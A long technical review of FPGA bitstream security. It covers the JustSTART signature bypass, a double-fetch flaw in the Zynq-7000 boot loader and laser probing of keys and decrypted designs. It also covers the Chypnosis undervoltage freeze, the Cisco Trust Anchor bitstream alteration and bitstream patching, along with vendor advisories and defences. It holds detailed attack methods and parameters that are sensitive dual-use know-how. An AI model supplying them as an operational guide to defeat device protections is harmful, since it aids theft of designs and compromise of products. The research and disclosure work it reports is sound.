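The simplest fuzzer that found JustSTART used a bitstream signed with the wrong key on a board with the signature fuse burned, so the chip should never have started. The fuzzer inserted three commands at the unsigned end of the file and tried 32 values for each, for a total of 32,768 combinations. The run took 17 hours, or a little under two seconds per test.

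Two combinations started the chip without an error. They differed only in the order of two commands. The researchers recognised them as part of the normal start-up sequence, then confirmed the attack with a complete design whose signature they had deliberately made invalid.

A Xilinx patent helped make the search practical. It mentions a test mode that accepts much shorter bitstreams, and the researchers found that the chips on sale still had it. Using this mode cut the time to load a bitstream from about 20 seconds to two. At 20 seconds each, the 32,768 tests would have taken more than a week.

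Before the search, the researchers already suspected that the unsigned end of the file was worth attacking, and they configured ConFuzz to recognize a successful attack. They reported that tests built around a specific idea led to more serious attacks than random tests did. Still, three different fuzzers found JustSTART, so the discovery did not depend on one lucky choice.

The UltraScale+ setup could test at most 2²¹ bitstreams a day (about two million), which is too slow for fuzzing to show that an engine is safe. At that rate, trying every value of a single 32-bit register would take 2,048 days, more than five years, and the most interesting flaws may involve several registers at once.

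Some other results are still unexplained. Certain values in one undocumented register made an UltraScale+ chip stop responding until the researchers cut its power. Some values also marked the battery-backed key for deletion. An attacker who can reach a configuration port might use such behaviour to disable a device, even if they can't load a working design.

### Encryption as a repair for signatures

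The researchers reported JustSTART on 27 February 2023, and AMD acknowledged the report the next day. AMD published its advisory almost a year later, on 13 February 2024. AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024) confirms that attackers can load arbitrary bitstreams onto chips that use RSA without enforcing encryption. In a separate bulletin, AMD rated the flaw, CVE-2023-20570, as medium severity and described the attacker as local.

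AMD's remedy is to burn the fuse that makes the chip reject unencrypted bitstreams. An attacker must then supply an encrypted design. If the chip also enforces signatures, it decrypts the design only after the signature check succeeds, so the attacker can no longer skip the check.

The encryption key does not have to be secret for this to work. AMD sets no particular requirements for handling the key if a developer does not need confidentiality. An attacker who knows the key can encrypt a design but cannot sign it.

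Developers therefore need to burn both fuses. Ender and colleagues point out that enforced signatures block Starbleed and enforced encryption blocks JustSTART.

Many developers had good reasons to choose signatures without encryption. An open-source design, for example, doesn't need to be kept secret. Xilinx had also advised customers not to burn the encryption fuse unless they needed it, and one of its application notes discussed signing unencrypted bitstreams. Ender and colleagues thought that scattered and inconsistent documentation could lead other developers to make the same choice by mistake. They reported that Xilinx would update its documents.

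The National Security Agency (NSA) had made a similar recommendation in December 2022, in a guide for the Defense Department on keeping adversaries from interfering with FPGA-based systems. As Ender and colleagues note, the guide recommended only authentication against an adversary who swaps the bitstream for another, and it left cases that require confidentiality to other reports.

The NSA's 2022 advice on swapped bitstreams was sound in principle, but on UltraScale chips authentication could fail without enforced encryption. Any project that followed the advice on those chips needs to enforce encryption as well. The NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* page dates the revised version, *DoD Microelectronics* (2024), to 13 May 2024, exactly three months after AMD's advisory. The date alone does not show whether the advice on swapped bitstreams changed.

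### The Zynq-7000 boot loader

The Zynq-7000 is an older Zynq chip with 7-series fabric. Its processors can check RSA signatures, which ordinary 7-series FPGAs cannot do. After Starbleed, Xilinx told customers that the Zynq-7000 was resistant because it authenticated everything during start-up.

*Achilles Heel in Secure Boot* (Ravi, Jati and Bhasin, 2024) reported a mistake in that process. The mistake had been present for more than ten years in the first-stage boot loader, an open-source program that Xilinx supplied to its customers.

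Before loading anything else, the loader reads and saves a table that lists the remaining software and the bitstream, including whether each item needs a signature check. If the signature fuse is burned, the loader then reads the table from external memory again, this time with its signature. It verifies the new copy but uses the one it saved earlier.

A normal memory chip returns the same table both times the loader reads it, but an attacker who controls the memory can return an altered table for the loader to save and the genuine one for it to verify. The loader then uses the altered table and runs unsigned software. Programmers call this kind of bug a double fetch.

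To demonstrate the attack, Ravi and colleagues built a circuit that switches between two memory cards during start-up. The chip stopped responding after the switch, apparently because it was still trying to communicate with the original card. They got around this with a small change to the loader, which a real attacker could not make because the loader is encrypted and signed. They acknowledge that their setup was therefore not yet a practical attack. The flaw is plain from the source code, however, and they expect that purpose-built hardware able to alter the data at exactly the right moment would exploit it without the change to the loader.

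Once they could run their own software on the processor, the researchers used it to carry out Starbleed on the chip's fabric. Each attempt gave them one 32-bit word, and then they had to cut the power and start again. They estimate that a 3.85-megabyte bitstream would take 46 days, but at the speed they give, 32 bits per second, it would take about 11. Both times are much longer than Starbleed needs on an ordinary 7-series FPGA, but an owner with a spare board could leave the attack running that long.

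Xilinx patched this flaw quickly because it was in software. The researchers reported it on 8 March 2022, and on 25 March Xilinx released a corrected loader that reads the table only once and authenticates it immediately. AMD's *Design Advisory for Zynq-7000* (2022) followed in April and describes the exploit as a physical attack. NIST's *CVE-2022-23822*, the flaw's entry in the US vulnerability database, also lists a software patch as the remedy.

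The same mistake in the boot ROM would have been permanent, so the researchers looked for it there too. They had no access to the ROM's code, but they could record what it read from the memory card. The ROM fetched 230 blocks when loading the signed boot loader, and reading everything twice would have taken about 455. The boot ROM therefore does not have this flaw, though it could have others.

### Repairing devices already in use

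| Flaw | Where it lies | Remedy without a new chip |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked boot header, Zynq UltraScale+ | Silicon (boot ROM) | Use signed boot |
| Attacks on encryption and checksum, UltraScale and UltraScale+ | Silicon, exposed by unsafe settings | Use recommended settings |
| JustSTART, UltraScale and UltraScale+ | Silicon | Enforce encryption as well as signatures |
| Table read twice, Zynq-7000 | Boot loader software | Install the patched loader |

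Developers have more options than they had with Starbleed, because they can avoid even the silicon flaws by changing how they use the chip. But most of these remedies must be in place before an attacker has the device, since an owner who wants to load a forbidden design has no reason to burn another fuse or install a safer loader.

The Zynq-7000 patch is also vulnerable to replay. The chip's fuses hold its primary key permanently, so someone who kept a copy of the old signed boot files should be able to restore them and use the flaw again. On the later Zynq UltraScale+, AMD lets developers revoke a key, and the chip then rejects everything that depends on it. Revocation prevents the replay only if the developer signs the new loader with a different key and revokes the old one on every device.

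## Reading designs and keys through the back of the chip, 2016 to 2026

Power and radiation measurements pick up the activity of a whole decryptor, and vendors responded by limiting how much an attacker could measure. In 2016, researchers at the Technische Universität Berlin began to read individual signals and memory cells instead, using laser microscopes that the chip industry had developed for finding faults. Within two years they had read a decrypted bitstream from a 7-series chip and a key from an UltraScale chip.

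### How a laser reads a transistor

A chip's transistors lie in a thin layer on its front, under many layers of metal wiring that block the view. The back is plain silicon, which absorbs visible light but lets near-infrared light through.

Silicon absorbs a photon only if the photon has enough energy to free an electron from its bond, about 1.12 electronvolts. A photon's energy depends on its wavelength:

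E ≈ 1.24/λ

Here E is in electronvolts and λ is in micrometres. Red light at 0.65 micrometres has about 1.9 electronvolts per photon, so silicon absorbs it. The lasers in these experiments mostly had a wavelength of about 1.3 micrometres, or 0.95 electronvolts per photon, so most of their light passes through the silicon.

Many modern FPGAs come in flip-chip packages, which hold the chip face down, so its back is on top and easy to reach. Some packages leave the silicon bare, while others cover it with a lid or epoxy that the attacker has to remove.

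Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues explain in *No Place to Hide* how reflected laser light reveals when a transistor switches. The beam enters through the back of the chip, crosses the transistor layer, reflects off the metal behind it and returns to a detector. The voltage at a transistor slightly changes how the silicon there absorbs and refracts light, so when the transistor switches, the brightness of the returning beam changes by around one part in 10,000.

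Noise hides such a small change, so the attacker makes the chip repeat the same operation and averages the results. Averaging N repetitions reduces random noise by a factor of √N. If the noise is 10 times as strong as the signal, 10,000 repetitions reduce it to a tenth of the signal.

The microscope can hold its beam on one spot and record how the voltage there changes over time. It can also scan the beam across the chip and keep only brightness changes at one chosen frequency, producing a map in which every spot that switches at that frequency appears bright. Attackers usually make a map to find the right wire and then fix the beam on it to read the data.

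### A proof of concept on a 60 nm chip

The Berlin group first tried this in 2016 on an Altera Cyclone IV, a chip built on a 60-nanometre process. They loaded the chip's fabric with a small circuit that imitated a newer way of protecting bitstream keys, and attacked that circuit instead of Altera's own decryptor.

In that scheme, the device stores only a scrambled key. At start-up, a physical unclonable function supplies a second, chip-specific key, and the chip XORs the two to get the real key. Vendors liked the scheme because an attacker who opens a switched-off chip finds no usable key.

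The experiment used eight-bit keys. The stored key was 10101101 and the chip-specific key was 11011011, so the real key was 01110110. The researchers reset the circuit five million times a second. In every cycle, a register that receives a 1 switches on and off again, while a register that receives a 0 does not switch. A map of everything switching at five megahertz showed bright spots for 1s and dark spots for 0s, so the researchers could read all three keys directly from the image.

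They also built a version that moved the key through a chain of registers one bit at a time. Every bit passed through the first register, so they fixed the beam there and recorded the sequence. Averaging 100,000 cycles was enough, which takes a tenth of a second at one million resets a second.

A second attack targeted the chip-specific circuit, which contained ring oscillators. These are loops of logic gates that switch continuously at slightly different speeds on each chip, and the circuit produces the key by comparing those speeds. The researchers measured an oscillator's frequency with the laser, and an attacker who measured every oscillator could predict the key. At higher power, the laser's heat changed the frequency by about 0.15 percent, but measuring all the oscillators the same way would cancel out the effect.

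The conditions favoured the researchers, who had designed the target and knew where its registers were. They had also ground the chip down to 25 micrometres, although they thought this step unnecessary. A real attacker would first have to find the right few wires in an undocumented circuit.

The laser spot was about one micrometre wide, so it was also unclear whether the method would work on smaller transistors. Lohrke and colleagues argued that it would, because the attacker does not need to distinguish single transistors. Each logic element on the Cyclone IV was about six micrometres high, and several neighbouring transistors in it carried the same signal.

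### A decrypted bitstream from the Kintex-7

A year later, the same group attacked the bitstream decryptor in a commercial 28-nanometre FPGA. In *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing*, Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues (2017) read decrypted bitstream data without knowing how the chip's circuits were laid out and without altering its package or silicon.

Lecture slides by Rahman and Asadi (2021), in *Applications of optical analysis in Reverse-Engineering*, identify the target as a Xilinx Kintex-7 on a development board and the microscope as a Hamamatsu PHEMOS-1000, the same model used in 2016. The slides also show how the researchers located different parts of the chip.

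They first mapped the clock activity while the chip loaded an unencrypted bitstream, then again while it loaded an encrypted one. An area that was active only for the encrypted bitstream had to be the AES decryptor.

Next, the researchers had to find the wires that carried the decrypted data. They encrypted a bitstream whose contents alternated between 1 and 0. The encrypted pattern looks random, but decryption restores it, so the wires carrying it switch at a predictable frequency. A map of the activity at that frequency showed where the data left the decryptor and where it entered the main configuration circuit. An attacker can do this on a practice chip with their own key, because every chip of the same model has the same layout.

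Finally, they fixed the beam on those wires and recorded the data. The optical analysis, including working out the security-related circuits, took less than 10 working days. Anyone repeating the attack on the same model could skip most of that work.

The experiment supported the argument about transistor size. Rahman and Asadi explain that the distance between wires carrying different data limits how large the spot can be, and this distance can be much larger than the smallest feature on the chip. A one-micrometre spot was therefore enough on a chip with 28-nanometre features.

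Like Starbleed, the attack reveals the design but not the AES key, so the attacker must repeat the microscope work for each new version of the design.

### Heating the key memory of an UltraScale chip

UltraScale chips can defend against repeated measurements with a counter in the key memory that limits restarts. The chip erases its battery-backed key when the count passes the limit. In *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation* (2018), Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues judged that this made optical probing of the decryptor ineffective, and instead attacked the stored key while the chip was switched off.

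The battery line powers almost nothing except the key memory, so even a tiny change in the memory's current is easy to measure. With the main power off, the chip can't detect an attack, count restarts or erase anything.

The method uses the laser as a heater. Each memory cell contains two inverters that keep each other in a fixed state, with some of their transistors on and the others off. When the beam warms one end of a transistor, the temperature difference creates a small voltage, as in a thermocouple. If the heated transistor is on, this voltage reaches the gate of another transistor that is off and makes it leak slightly more current. The voltage has almost no effect if the heated transistor is off, because it has no path to the rest of the cell.

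A cell holding a 1 has the opposite transistors switched on from a cell holding a 0. The researchers scanned the beam across the memory and plotted the battery current at each position. In one cell they examined, a 0 appeared as a diagonal line from top left to bottom right, and a 1 as a line from bottom left to top right.

The researchers tested a 20-nanometre Kintex UltraScale on a development board. The chip's flip-chip package exposed the silicon, so it needed no preparation. A floor plan in Xilinx's design software showed roughly where the configuration circuits were. The first scans found two structures that affected the battery current, but only one of them changed when the researchers deactivated the key storage. To locate each bit, they then loaded keys with only that bit set. The bits were in numerical order.

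Finding and mapping the memory took about seven hours. After that, the researchers could extract a key in less than 15 minutes. Their software subtracted an image of the empty memory from an image of the memory holding a key, then read the bits from the difference. It made no errors on seven test keys, five of them random.

The seven hours matter because an attacker would probably rent the microscope from a failure-analysis laboratory or a university rather than buy one. *Evaluation of Low-Cost Thermal Laser Stimulation for Data Extraction and Key Readout* (Krachenfels, Lohrke et al., 2020) later investigated cheaper equipment for the same kind of attack.

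The cells measured 2.8 by 3.1 micrometres, about ten times the width of ordinary memory cells on a 20-nanometre chip. Lohrke and colleagues thought that Xilinx had chosen large cells for reliability and long battery life. They expected the attack to work on later chips, down to about five nanometres, with a better lens and if the key cells kept the same proportions.

The attack bypasses the main security advantage of battery-backed storage over eFuses, because the chip cannot erase its key while it is off. Switching to eFuses would not clearly be safer, since researchers had already reported reading fuse contents with a scanning electron microscope. Lohrke and colleagues instead built a prototype circuit that protects the memory even when the FPGA has no main power.

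#### Scrambled keys and copied products

UltraScale chips can also store the design's decryption key in scrambled form and recover it using a second key built into the silicon. A developer can then give a contract manufacturer the scrambled key without revealing the real one.

In this case, a laser attack on the battery-backed memory recovers only the scrambled key, so the attacker can't decrypt the bitstream. They can still clone the product, because the built-in key is the same in every UltraScale device. They can load the scrambled key and a copy of the encrypted bitstream into another device, which will decrypt the bitstream itself. Actel's 60RS allowed the same kind of copying.

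RSA signatures don't prevent this cloning either, because the copied bitstream still carries a valid signature. A developer can have the design check the chip's identity number before it starts. If the developer has programmed that number into user fuses, an attacker might load their own design on the original device, read the number and burn it into the copy. Enforcing signatures prevents the attacker from loading that design. The factory-set serial number is safer because nobody can change it on the copy, but the developer then needs a separate bitstream for each device.

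### The error check that rereads the design

The 2017 attack on the Kintex-7 read the design as it was being loaded into the fabric. In 2026, researchers showed that an attacker can also read it afterwards, while the product is running normally.

Radiation sometimes flips bits in an FPGA's configuration memory, which can alter the circuit. The 7-series therefore has a function called Readback CRC, which repeatedly reads the configuration and compares its checksum with the expected value. It can detect and correct flipped bits, and safety regulations often require such protection.

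This internal check moves the decrypted design across the silicon even when the chip blocks ordinary readback. In *Leakback CRC*, Seifert, Paar and colleagues (2026) used a laser to observe these reads on a 7-series FPGA and reconstructed the full netlist, which lists the circuit's logic elements and their connections.

Optical probing relies on averaging repeated measurements of the same signal. A wire at the decryptor's output carries each part of the design once per start-up, so averaging there requires many restarts. Readback CRC rereads the whole design repeatedly while the product runs, so a limit on restarts should offer little protection against probing during readback.

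The attack does not recover data that changes while the design is running, such as a session key that a network device has just negotiated, because the error check does not cover that data. It can still recover a key that the developer wrote into the design as a constant, since that key is part of the configuration.

Recovering the configuration data is only part of understanding a design. Karadağ and colleagues divide FPGA reverse engineering into four steps: learning the bitstream format, extracting the bitstream, decrypting it and converting it into a netlist. Optical probing gets past the decryption step. Conversion tools already worked well on some chips. Several recovered all or nearly all the look-up tables in their tests, though some of those tests used only very small circuits.

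On the 7-series, an attacker with access to JTAG or SelectMAP has little reason to use a laser, because Starbleed recovers the design in hours with a cheap microcontroller. Leakback CRC matters more for products that block those ports and for other chips with a similar error check. Seifert and colleagues discuss how the attack might apply to other FPGAs, but their case study covers only the 7-series.

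#### One discovery or two

AMD announced the weakness on 10 February 2026. In *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026), it confirms that an attacker could recover the configuration data of an encrypted bitstream this way. AMD credits seven researchers with reporting the problem, among them Thomas Eisenbarth and David Oswald.

None of them wrote *Leakback CRC*, which is by Jean-Pierre Seifert, Christof Paar, Maik Ender, Felix Hahn, Lars Renkes and Antonio Saavedra. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a bulletin on an unrelated attack, lists Eisenbarth at the University of Lübeck and Oswald at the University of Birmingham, whereas Ender and Paar have long worked together in Bochum.

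This suggests that two teams found the same leak, though they may or may not have done so independently. AMD didn't explain in its bulletin how the seven discovered it or whether they had contact with the other group.

### Decrypted data at the internal port

Moving decryption into the fabric, one of the remedies proposed after Starbleed, creates another place to probe, because the decryptor has to pass the decrypted design to the configuration engine through ICAP, the internal reconfiguration port.

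Antonio Saavedra, one of the Leakback CRC authors, reported that a laser can read data at the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP). AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)*, published on 2 September 2026, says that he demonstrated this on an Artix-7 during partial reconfiguration. AMD believes that other 7-series and Zynq-7000 chips have the same weakness if they decrypt bitstreams in the fabric.

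Even a decryptor that used masking, changed its key after every few blocks and authenticated everything before decrypting it would not prevent this attack, because its output would still have to cross the port in readable form. The attack recovers whatever partial bitstreams the design loads this way, but not the decryption key.

The attacker needs specialised laboratory equipment and access to the back of the silicon. According to AMD, the 7-series was not meant to withstand such attacks. It advises customers at higher risk to use tamper-responsive enclosures or coatings that make the chip hard to reach.

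### Freezing a chip before its alarms can act

Developers can also build defences into their designs. Khalaj Monfared, Mitard and colleagues (2024), in *LaserEscape*, tested such a defence on a 28-nanometre FPGA and found that it reliably detected optical probing and countered it without interrupting the chip's work. It used partial reconfiguration to change the circuit during an attack, so the target didn't stay in one place. Such a defence works only once the design is running, so it can't protect the first bitstream as it loads into an unconfigured FPGA.

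Other defences erase secrets when the clock or supply voltage behaves abnormally. They address attacks that read stored values while nothing is switching. Such readings take far longer than a clock cycle, so the attacker has to stop the clock and keep the data in place. A sensor can detect the stopped clock and trigger the design to overwrite its keys.

Mitard, Dumitru and colleagues (2025), in *Chypnosis*, found a method that stops the clock and also prevents the response. The name combines "chip" and "hypnosis", according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Researchers Uncover New Security Vulnerability in FPGA Chips*, which lists the paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

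The attack works because a memory cell can hold its value at a lower voltage than a circuit needs to switch. The researchers lowered a Kintex-7's core supply from 1 volt to 0.555 volts. At that level the clock stopped and logic gates could no longer drive one another, but registers and configuration memory kept their contents. If the voltage falls too far, the memory loses its data and the chip has to load its bitstream again. If the voltage returns to normal before that happens, the chip resumes where it stopped. A PolarFire SoC, a flash-based chip from Microchip, stayed frozen without losing data between about 0.9 and 0.2 volts.

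#### Why the alarms failed

The voltage has to fall quickly to avoid detection. With an ordinary laboratory power supply, the drop took about 400 milliseconds on the Kintex-7, and the chip's built-in voltage sensor raised an alarm. A faster source cut this to 80 microseconds and triggered no alarm, because the circuits that should have responded stopped before the sensor had finished converting the voltage into a number.

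On the PolarFire SoC, a voltage drop over 61.6 milliseconds triggered the alarms, but one over 430 nanoseconds did not. The researchers had set the chip to erase itself immediately if its voltage or clock sensor detected a problem, but the faster drop did not cause it to erase anything. They had first removed most of the capacitors that steady the board's voltage. The boards for their AMD chips had no such capacitors on the core supply, which made the fast drop easier than it would be on many products.

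Clock sensors that the researchers built in the fabric failed for a different reason. They detected the stopped clock and raised an alarm, but the chip could not respond by overwriting the register with random data, because it no longer had the clock pulse and working logic this requires. The alarm handler of OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip, also failed to respond when the researchers ran it on an FPGA.

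#### Reading the frozen data

The reflected-light methods of 2016 and 2017 depend on switching, so they show nothing on a frozen chip. A related technique, laser logic state imaging, adds a small ripple to the supply voltage. Only transistors that are on pass the ripple along and make the reflected light flicker. Mitard and colleagues used this technique to tell a stored 0 from a stored 1 in a frozen register, though the contrast was weaker than at normal voltage.

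They also tried a method that needs no laser. Stored values slightly affect how a chip's power network reflects radio waves, so the researchers sent in signals at a range of frequencies and measured the reflections. They first took 20,000 measurements with known data to learn how each bit changed the reflections.

The researchers targeted the masked AES circuit that OpenTitan uses. It splits each key byte into three random-looking parts, and a single part reveals nothing about the key. Masking protects against ordinary power analysis because the parts change constantly, but they stay fixed on a frozen chip. The researchers recovered all 24 bits of the three parts and combined them to get the first byte of the key. This took one measurement, which the instrument made by averaging 400 readings.

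Chypnosis therefore exposes data in the registers of a running design, including keys in use when the chip freezes. Mitard and colleagues mention a bitstream decryptor as a possible target but did not attack one, so their work does not show that the method can extract a bitstream key from the configuration engine. An attacker would also have to freeze the chip while the key was in a register, and AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* notes that well-designed applications keep keys there only briefly.

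In the December 2025 revision of this bulletin, AMD considered the Kintex-7 and Artix-7 affected and was still investigating the UltraScale families, Versal and several others.

#### Clearing registers without a clock

Many flip-flops have an asynchronous reset, an input that forces them to a fixed value without a clock pulse. Mitard and colleagues also found that this input still works while the chip is frozen, so a clock monitor's alarm can use it to clear sensitive registers directly.

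However, setting every register to 0 would create a new leak. Only the stored 1s would flip, so the current during the reset would reveal how many 1s the key contained. To prevent this, the researchers use two flip-flops for each secret bit, one that resets to 0 and one that resets to 1. One of the two, chosen at random, stores the bit, and the other stores its opposite.

Suppose the secret bit is 1. If the random choice puts it in the flip-flop that resets to 0, the other one holds a 0 and resets to 1, so both flip. If the random choice puts it in the flip-flop that resets to 1, the other one holds a 0 and resets to 0, so neither flips. For a secret bit of 0, the two cases are reversed. Either way, it is equally likely that both flip-flops change or that neither does, so the current does not reveal the bit.

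The improved monitor stopped the attack on both the AMD and the Microchip FPGAs. On a small AES circuit, it increased the number of look-up tables from 1,387 to 4,075, raised power use by 23 percent, and reduced the maximum clock speed from 197 to 151 megahertz. The researchers describe the overhead as modest, and almost all the extra look-up tables come from the earlier clock sensor that they improved.

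AMD recommends a clock monitor with asynchronous reset to customers concerned about the attack. It believes the monitor can work but has not confirmed this. Developers can add one to their own designs but not to the configuration engine, whose circuits are fixed.

### From reading a design to loading a new one

These attacks all read data from the chip. Whether the attacker can then load a design of their own depends on what they read and which checks the developer switched on.

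| Attack | What the attacker gets | Can the attacker load a new design? |
|---|---|---|
| Probing the Kintex-7 decryptor (2017) | The design | Possible in theory, but slow |
| Heating the UltraScale key memory (2018) | The stored AES key, and the design unless the key is scrambled | Yes, unless the key is scrambled or the chip enforces signatures |
| Leakback CRC (2026) | The design, without changing data | Not directly |
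| Probing ICAP (2026) | Partial bitstreams | Not directly |
| Chypnosis (2025) | Data and keys in a running design | Not directly |

The heating attack is the most powerful because it reveals the unscrambled key. AES-GCM uses a single key for encryption and authentication, so an attacker who has it can forge bitstreams as well as decrypt them. Enforcing signatures prevents the forgery, but the attacker can still decrypt the existing design.

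Probing the Kintex-7 decryptor gives the attacker a decryption oracle, so the forgery method from Starbleed would work in principle. The Kintex-7 bitstream in the Starbleed tests has about 418,000 AES blocks. Forging all of it optically would be far harder than with Starbleed, because the attacker would have to measure each block separately, with enough repetitions to average out the noise.

Leakback CRC does not provide such an oracle, because the error check rereads only a design that the chip has already accepted. An attacker who recovers the design can still alter it and load it without encryption, unless the developer has burned the fuse that requires encrypted bitstreams.

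Chypnosis could also indirectly threaten products that decrypt and authenticate partial bitstreams in the fabric. If the decryptor uses symmetric authentication, its key has to be in the fabric's registers or memory while it runs. An attacker who froze the chip then and read the whole key could create partial bitstreams that the product would accept. Nobody has demonstrated this attack. A design that checked signatures instead would hold only a public key, which can't be used to sign forged bitstreams.

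## Altered and copied bitstreams in fielded products

Researchers usually test bitstream attacks on development boards, using their own designs. In 2019, a team at Red Balloon Security instead altered the unencrypted bitstream in a commercial Cisco router.

### Cisco's Trust Anchor

Cisco introduced its Trust Anchor module in 2013 to ensure that its routers, switches and firewalls start only with genuine software. The module is the device's root of trust, which means every later check depends on it. *Defeating Cisco Trust Anchor* (Kataria, Housley and colleagues, 2019) examines the version in the ASR 1001-X, a router for large organisations that cost about $10,000. In this router, the module is a circuit in a Xilinx Spartan-6 FPGA.

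At power-up, the FPGA loads its bitstream from a dedicated flash chip. The bitstream also contains the first instructions for the router's main processor. The FPGA checks these instructions and the bootloader, the program that the processor runs next. If the bootloader is not genuine, the FPGA resets the processor through one of its pins. Otherwise, the bootloader checks the operating system before starting it.

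The FPGA could not authenticate its own bitstream, and software on the router could overwrite the flash chip that held it. The program Cisco included for updating the bitstream did not check where a new file came from. Anyone with full control of the router's operating system could therefore reprogram the FPGA, which was meant to protect the router from altered software.

### Disabling the check with 15 bytes

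The researchers let the check run and fail, but stopped the FPGA from resetting the processor afterwards. They would have had to work out the FPGA's logic to disable the check or replace the signature it used.

This made the problem much smaller, because a Spartan-6 has tens of thousands of logic cells but at most about 550 pins. For each pin, the researchers generated two bitstreams that differed only in whether the pin was held at 1 or 0, then combined them by exclusive-or. If part of one file is 01101001 and the same part of the other is 01101011, the result is 00000010, so the seventh bit controls the pin. They then found by trial and error which pin reset the processor.

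The final change affected 15 bytes, and the researchers also had to correct 154 bits of CRC checksums. The router then ran a modified bootloader indefinitely. It could still have displayed an error about the failed check, but a modified bootloader can hide that message.

Cisco delayed the reset for about 100 seconds after a failed check, which made the research easier. The team used this time to study the bootloader and the processor's first instructions as they ran.

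Red Balloon Security named the flaw with three angry cat emojis, pronounced "Thrangrycat", and showed that an attacker could exploit it over a network. As in a remote Starbleed attack, the attacker reaches the FPGA through a networked processor on the same board. The team took control of that processor through a flaw in the router's web interface. jamchamb, who discovered the web flaw, explains in *cisco iosxe webui rce* that exploiting it first seemed to require an administrator's password. A second web flaw, which the company disclosed later, let an attacker use cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page makes an administrator's browser send the attacker's command.

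The altered bitstream survives a restart and can block later updates to the flash chip. An intruder who alters the bitstream before the owner installs Cisco's fix can therefore block the fix.

### Cisco's response

Cisco (2019) published an advisory on 13 May 2019, the day Red Balloon disclosed the flaw. Cisco offered no workaround but promised free software updates for every affected product. When it last revised the advisory in November, some updates were still due in December or later. In most cases, the customer had to reprogram a hardware component that the device needs for normal operation. If the reprogramming failed, the device could become unusable and need replacing.

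Cisco's list of affected products covers more than 100 product families, by Red Balloon's count. Newman (2019), in *A Cisco Router Bug Has Massive Global Implications*, wrote that attackers might be able to defeat the Trust Anchor on hundreds of millions of devices. However, the researchers had demonstrated the attack on only one model. Cisco pointed out that an attacker needs administrator access and a way into the underlying operating system, and that an exploit for one hardware platform is unlikely to work on another. But the method for locating pin settings applies to the whole Spartan-6 family, so an attacker would not have to start from scratch each time.

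Cisco traced the flaw to an improper check in the code that manages updates to the FPGA. Correcting that code blocks the researchers' method, but the FPGA still cannot authenticate its bitstream. Someone who finds another way to write to the flash chip, or attaches a programmer to it, could make the same change. Kataria and colleagues concluded that a proper fix requires new hardware, but these devices can stay in service for 10 to 20 years.

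They advised manufacturers to use a root of trust that nobody can alter and not to let an FPGA pin control the processor's reset. They also suggested filling unused parts of the FPGA with dummy logic, which would make it harder to insert a new circuit. This would not have stopped their attack, which did not insert one. An FPGA that enforced a sound signature check would have rejected the altered bitstream however it reached the flash chip.

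### Replacing a design and changing one

The Red Balloon team had to keep most of Cisco's design. The router's processor gets its first instructions from the FPGA, so an unrelated design would have kept the router from starting.

An attacker who doesn't need the old design can replace it, which is much easier than altering it. They write a new design and use the vendor's normal software to turn it into a bitstream. They have to know how the FPGA's pins connect to the rest of the board, but not what any bit in the file means. The only other requirement is that the chip accepts the new bitstream. An owner might replace the design this way to run their own computation on an FPGA board.

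To change a design, an attacker has to find the relevant parts of the existing circuit, know which bits of the secret format control them, and avoid disturbing everything else. The vendor's software is little help because it is made to produce bitstreams, not to turn them back into circuits.

However, partial knowledge of the format can be enough to alter a bitstream. In *Patching FPGAs*, Puschner, Becker and colleagues (2024) added new circuits to a finished 7-series bitstream. They used Project X-Ray's incomplete map of the format to find unused logic cells and wiring, placed the new circuits there, and connected them to the existing signals. They changed only the bits that the addition required, so the parts of the design that they could not interpret kept working.

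They tested this on OpenTitan, the open-source security chip design, which used 51,756 look-up tables on their FPGA.

| Added circuit | Look-up tables added | Bits changed | Time for automated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder for internal signals | 34 | 8,541 | 108 s |
| Circuit that leaks an AES key | 257 | 23,601 | 265 s |
| Circuit that alters single processor instructions | 36 | 4,700 | 83 s |
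| Circuit that inserts a sequence of instructions | 412 | 32,715 | 502 s |

The key-leaking circuit makes OpenTitan encrypt its secret key under a key that the attacker knows, then send the result in place of an ordinary encrypted message block. The recipient cannot decrypt that block correctly but might mistake the failure for a transmission error. The largest of the four changes affected about 4 kilobytes of a 9.3-megabyte file.

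The times are for a laptop and leave out most of the work, including designing the extra circuit. The researchers found the signals they needed by reading OpenTitan's source code, but an attacker with only a bitstream would have to find them by reverse engineering. Many early attempts failed, with OpenTitan halting or not responding, until the team corrected errors in how its tools chose cells and wires. The study also assumes that the attacker has already defeated any encryption or authentication.

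Puschner and colleagues recommend using FPGAs as trust anchors only where a manufacturer can reliably rule out altered bitstreams. They do not think self-tests in the design are enough, because an attacker who can change the design can also disable those tests.

### How long it takes to understand a design

Learning from a design takes an attacker more work than copying or altering it. Klix, Albartus and colleagues (2023), in *Stealing Maggie's Secrets*, measured this effort on an FPGA in Apple's iPhone 7, which Apple calls Maggie in the phone's firmware. The researchers knew from patents and leaked circuit diagrams that the chip controls the motor that makes the home button seem to click, but not how it does so.

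Apple ships the bitstream with the iPhone's publicly available firmware, and the chip, a low-cost Lattice iCE40, does not support encryption. The researchers extended Project IceStorm's map of the bitstream format and wrote a program that converted the bitstream into a netlist of 5,046 elements. Only 36 connections were missing an end, and the researchers later repaired them by hand.

Understanding the netlist took months because a netlist has no names or modules and does not show which flip-flops together hold a number, or the order of their bits. The team wrote software to find adders, counters and registers by their typical patterns, then corrected and extended the results by hand. They eventually assigned 83 percent of the elements to some larger structure.

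The team could not fully work out the logic that controls when each operation runs, so they recorded the chip's signals during use. To do this, they built a small adapter board that sat between the chip and the phone's circuit board. They then simulated the netlist with the recorded inputs and traced the values through it. Four multiplier units did nearly all the arithmetic. From the operations of these units, the team wrote a short program that produced the same outputs as the real chip.

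Even then, the team needed a signal-processing expert to explain what the program did. It was a control loop that measured the motor's movement and continually corrected it. They had recovered every filter setting exactly, the kind of detail a competitor would want.

Much of the time had gone into building tools, which cut one stage of the Maggie analysis from several weeks to a few days. That is a fairer comparison than the next design, which took only a few days but was an easier target. It was a signal-processing circuit with about a fifth as many elements, and it came with test inputs. The tools work less well on processors, whose parts are more interconnected, and separating the control logic remains an unsolved problem.

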